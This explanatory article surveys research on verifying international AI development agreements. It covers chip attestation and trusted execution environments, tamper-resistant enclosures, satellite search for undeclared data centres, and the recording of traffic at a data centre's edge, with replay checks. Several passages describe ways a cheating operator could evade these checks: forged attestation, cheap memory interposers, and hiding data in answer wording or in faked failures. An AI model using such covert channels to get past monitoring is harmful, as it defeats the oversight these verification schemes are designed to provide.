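The counter exposes missing certificates. If it stands at 500 and the inspected state produces only 499 certificates, the state has to explain the gap. The state could also add chips without the approved software to a cluster, so compliant chips would need to check that other chips run that software before exchanging data with them.

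Nvidia's attestation does much less than this, because it mostly describes the software present at launch. Baker and colleagues list the second step as an open research problem, since the inspected state may disguise its weights and data.

### What the surveys say about present hardware

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) discusses a simpler use. Two states could test a model inside a TEE and compare its hash with that of the deployed model, as in the enclave audits above. According to the survey, this is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, partly because they have had too little testing against real attackers. The survey estimates that a solution would take several years if the chips have flaws that nobody can repair.

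Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic, judging the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. Chip companies have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and they usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues allow that existing features might prove good enough, but they wrote in July 2025, three months before TEE.fail showed how cheaply an operator could forge attestation reports.

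*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It places attesting AI workloads well enough for governance on the third step, "requires R&D". It rates extending today's commercial attestation more favourably, as "near-term", but that rating does not cover resistance to a state with physical access to the hardware.

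Eight Nvidia Hopper GPUs or eight Blackwell GPUs can now share a confidential VM, so two states could test quite a large model on one protected server. According to Ansari and the November 2024 survey, Nvidia's protection works on only one GPU at a time, but that was true only of its early software.

Ansari uses the single-GPU limit to argue that TEEs suit small checks better than whole training runs. A weaker version of that argument holds under the corrected limit of eight GPUs, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still contain 12,500 protected groups. The higher limit also doesn't improve security, because an operator who can forge a report for one GPU can do the same for eight.

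### A chip that the rival designed

Attestation depends on the company that designed the chip and guards its keys. If a Chinese data centre runs Nvidia chips, the United States may trust the designer, but China may worry about hidden functions for spying or sabotage. If it runs Huawei chips, the United States would rely on a designer based in the state it is trying to check. Baker and colleagues plan for the possibility that the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user collude to deceive the verifying state, whereas hardware security research often assumes that at least the designer is honest.

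The two states could try to inspect the chip itself. The designer would first disclose the design. Inspectors would then pick finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare it with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by stripping 100 copies in parallel, each to a different depth. They would also have to search the design for backdoors, because a chip that matched a malicious design would pass the comparison.

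The GPU's designer can normally sign a firmware update at any time, so the agreement would have to revoke the designer's signing key and give both states a say over new versions.

This inspection would be slow and expensive, would reveal much of the designer's intellectual property, and might still miss something. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey the available techniques in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and conclude that none gives enough protection by itself.

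Another approach is to leave the GPU untrusted and add a smaller chip, or chiplet, that both states can examine. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes an open-source chiplet that the manufacturer would package underneath the GPU's memory, where it could see the data passing in and out. It could record what the memory holds and which instructions the GPU receives, or check a random selection of the GPU's calculations.

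A GPU can hardly train a large model without moving the weights through its memory, so training would be hard to hide from the chiplet even if the GPU misreported its work. The two states would still have to check that the factory installed the right chiplet, but that is a much smaller job than checking the 80 billion transistors of an H100. The chiplet must be installed during manufacture, so it would not help with the millions of GPUs already in use.

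### An attacker who owns the building

Ansari argues that protection against a state does not have to be perfect. Opening a chip and probing its circuits takes a specialised laboratory, and even a rich state could not do it to thousands of chips. It would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find later, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

The cheap attacks on memory slots weaken this argument. The DDRop interposer described earlier costs $159 in parts. Fitting one to each of the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU data centre would cost about $2 million, a trivial sum for a state. Keeping the technicians quiet and hiding the boards from inspectors would be harder.

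*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the AI chip, its memory and an extra "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, which would make both kinds of attack harder. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the chip's work or enforce agreed rules. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets, including the signing key. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

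*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor should withstand an attacker who gets through the enclosure. The processor also needs its own reliable clock, because some rules depend on time.

An enclosure around the GPU alone would leave the main processor's memory slots open to attacks like TEE.fail. Baker and colleagues also discuss enclosing a whole server, which would cover those slots.

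Estimates of how long this would take vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari points out that nobody has built the guarantee processor or tested it against physical attack. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip-based mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips.

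Seals, cameras and surprise inspections could start sooner. If the inspected state had opened 1% of its servers, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the opened ones. This works only if opening a server leaves a mark and the inspectors choose which servers to examine.

Enclosures that can disable a chip create a political problem, because a state will not want its rival to be able to shut down its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which AI chips need regular licences to keep working, but the inspected state grants the licences itself. It would issue them from a small set of known chips whose communications the verifying state can monitor. The verifying state would see how many chips were in use but could not turn any of them off.

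### Data centres that nobody declared

Attestation would not reveal a violation by a state that complied in every declared data centre but trained a forbidden model somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider finding hidden machines the part of an agreement most likely to fail as violations require less computing.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

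Those results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state disguises its data centres, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for.

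Four of the proposed agreements they compare would ban training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming 16-bit numbers and 34% of full speed, as in the earlier calculation for cloud customers.

| Limit in operations | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
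| 10²⁴ | 34 days | 3.4 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 11 months | 34 days | 3.4 days |
| 10²⁷ | 94 years | 9.4 years | 11 months |

An agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ could therefore tolerate some undetected small sites, but one with a limit of 10²⁴ could not, because a site that satellites would probably miss could exceed that limit in about a month. Several small sites could also share a training run. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

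The best way to deal with hidden machines is to track chips from the factory. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, they need to search for hidden machines only once, when the agreement starts.

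A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a fresh challenge, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. But anyone who extracts the chip's key can answer from somewhere else, and a hidden chip will not answer. Inspectors could at least start by asking about registered chips that do not reply.

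*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying verification methods on exported chips first, which would help enforce current US rules and show which methods are reliable enough for a treaty. The paper also considers on-site inspections and live video tours in which the auditor directs the camera.

A state may find it harder to hide the people who build an AI system than the chips they use. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, and anyone on a team that large might report a violation. They expect this safeguard to weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

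### Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose to avoid the need for a trusted chip by recording everything that enters or leaves a declared data centre, so that the inspected state must later account for it. This is meant to stop the state from getting the results of secret work out.

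The recorder sits between the data centre's gateway, which normally removes the encryption used on the internet, and the network that leads to the GPUs. It works like this:

1. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely, such as port numbers. Otherwise, those choices could carry a hidden message.
2. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
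3. A hash processor computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets.
4. The hash goes to the verifying state over a dedicated optical fibre, and both states note the time.

The hash commits the inspected state to the data, because that state cannot later find different data with the same hash. It also keeps the data secret, because the verifying state cannot work backwards from the hash to the data.

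Each state supplies some of the components and checks the other's with optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light and contain no processor to tamper with. A splitter on the outgoing fibre lets the inspected state confirm that the verifying state receives only hashes. The inspected state also controls the timing of the hashes, to guard against the hash processor signalling through small delays. Another splitter lets the verifying state check that the inspected state has not altered the hashes.

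The warden needs random values for the headers, and a state that chose those values could use them to send messages. The two states therefore generate them together. Each picks a secret number, *a* or *b*, and commits to it. Once both have committed, they reveal the numbers, and the warden uses

*r = a ⊕ b*

Neither state can change its number after seeing the other's, so *r* is random as long as one of them chose honestly. The states prepare these values in bulk, which avoids a delay for each packet.

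### Recomputing a sample

The verifying state keeps the hashes, and the inspected state keeps the data behind them. Later, the verifying state picks a hash and asks the inspected state to explain it.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and two users receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To account for that hash, the inspected state sends both prompts and both answers to a separate, secure cluster, along with a record of which tokens the hash covers. The cluster runs the declared model on the prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the result matches the original hash, the data centre's output was what that model would have produced.

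The verifying state needs to check only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With 3,200 checks, the verifying state has a 96% chance of catching a rival that falsified one record in a thousand, but only a 0.3% chance if the rival falsified one in a million. Sampling is therefore good for detecting a large flow of secret data but poor for detecting one short message.

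Recomputing the answers is difficult because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, so a replay may not produce exactly the same words. The inspected state would have to record details such as which requests it processed together, the kernel versions and the random seeds. Cankaya and colleagues say that inference can already be reproduced exactly under fixed conditions, and they cite software from the Chinese company DeepSeek that does so for a large model in regular use.

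The replay protocol is outside the scope of their paper. Baker and colleagues describe the kind of cluster it would need. The verifying state would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected state would control every connection and monitor what people took out of the facility. The verifying state may need the same type of chip as its rival to reproduce the results exactly, and would then also have any backdoor in that chip. One expert they interviewed said that emulating the chip on trusted hardware would take about 10,000 times as much computing. Cankaya and colleagues suggest running the untrusted chips anyway and recording their traffic in the same way.

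### What the recording would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. They assume that each token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, and that each packet has its own 32-byte hash.

| One year's records | Kept by | Amount | Hard drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Verifying state | 200 petabytes | About €3.6 million |
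| Data sent out | Inspected state | 1,260 petabytes | About €22.5 million |

The prices are based on €500 for a 28-terabyte drive and exclude spare copies, servers and electricity, but even the larger sum is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The amounts of data are also far higher than necessary, because hashing 100 packets together would cut the hashes to 2 petabytes, and the inspected state could store the tokens without most of the formatting.

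Hashing packets in groups also protects users' privacy. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifying state could hash every possible packet in advance and look up which token each hash matched. Unpredictable details such as timestamps would make this harder, but a future format might leave them out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover about seven tokens of ordinary text from a hash in a month, so they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing more packets together.

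The recorder itself should be cheap. The data centre in the example would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, and one $4,000 programmable chip could hash that much with most of its capacity to spare. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have a simulation that handles 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the example requires. Other researchers have built wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second, so the speed problem looks solvable.

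### What could still get out

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the replay has to tolerate small differences in wording, a cheat can hide information in those differences, which is why exact replay matters so much. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the cheat controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity.

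Faked hardware failures leak far less data. A cheat could send about 13 bits per faked failure by choosing when an answer breaks off. At the normal rate of 96 failures a day, that is roughly a kilobit.

The recorder also cannot show that no secret work took place. It captures only what crosses the edge, so a forbidden model could be kept inside the building until somebody found a way to use it there. Cankaya and colleagues argue in an appendix that enough successful replays would show that the GPUs had no time for anything else. This holds only if the verifying state also knows how busy the GPUs were, which the paper leaves to other methods to measure. Otherwise, an operator could declare half a data centre's capacity idle, use it for secret work and still pass every replay.

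The paper does not cover hidden data centres or whether the declared work follows the rules. It assumes that somebody guards the site against radio transmitters, signals sent through power lines and people carrying drives out. Its method does not limit secret messages coming in. Its estimates are for services that answer users' questions, so an agreement about training would also need a way to replay training runs.

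### Encrypted traffic and who has to reveal the keys

The recorder still works when traffic is encrypted, but what the inspected state must hand over then depends on where the encryption between the user and the service ends. The encryption that CC mode adds between the processor and the GPUs makes no difference, because that traffic never leaves the building.

| Encryption ends at | The recorder hashes | Needed for a replay | Who has it |
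|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre's gateway | Readable contents | Prompts and answers | The operator |
| A program inside a TEE | Ciphertext | Prompts, answers and session keys | The program and the user |

In both cases, the replay also needs the model's weights and the details of how it ran. All of this goes to the secure cluster, and the verifying state should learn only whether the hashes match.

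If encryption ends inside a TEE, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the inspected state save the session keys and reveal them after the sessions end. The state must save the keys during each session because modern internet encryption creates new keys for each connection, and no master key can recover them later. A false key would decrypt the recorded traffic into gibberish, so the state could not easily pass off one conversation as another. But it could claim to have lost a key, so the agreement would have to treat a missing key as a failed check.

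A working TEE keeps those keys from the operator. They would be kept only if the tenant built its program to save them, which private AI services promise not to do. A service such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute could not account for its traffic unless its users had kept their own keys and prompts. An agreement that relied on replays would have to exempt these services or require them to keep logs.

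The program could encrypt its logs so that only the secure cluster could read them, which would protect users from the operator. But users would then need attestation to show that the program did this, so they would be relying on the chips again.

A cheating state could also hide messages in its choice of keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys jointly, in the same way as the random values for packet headers. In the method they describe, both states learn the result, so the verifying state would hold the keys to its rival's live traffic. Its intelligence agencies could read that traffic if they could tap the internet cables outside. The inspected state could prevent this by keeping its half of each key secret until somebody challenged the record.

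CC mode interferes with taps inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues consider placing taps between servers, or between individual GPUs, to detect secret work directly. Each tap between servers could carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would keep only random samples. If CC mode encrypts this traffic, somebody has to release the keys to chips that the inspected state supervises. If the hardware doesn't allow that, the data centre has to run with CC mode off.

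A state would lose little by turning off confidential computing in its own data centre, where it has no need to hide its models from the operator. Confidential computing is more useful in the secure cluster, because both states have secrets there and both can guard the machines against tampering.
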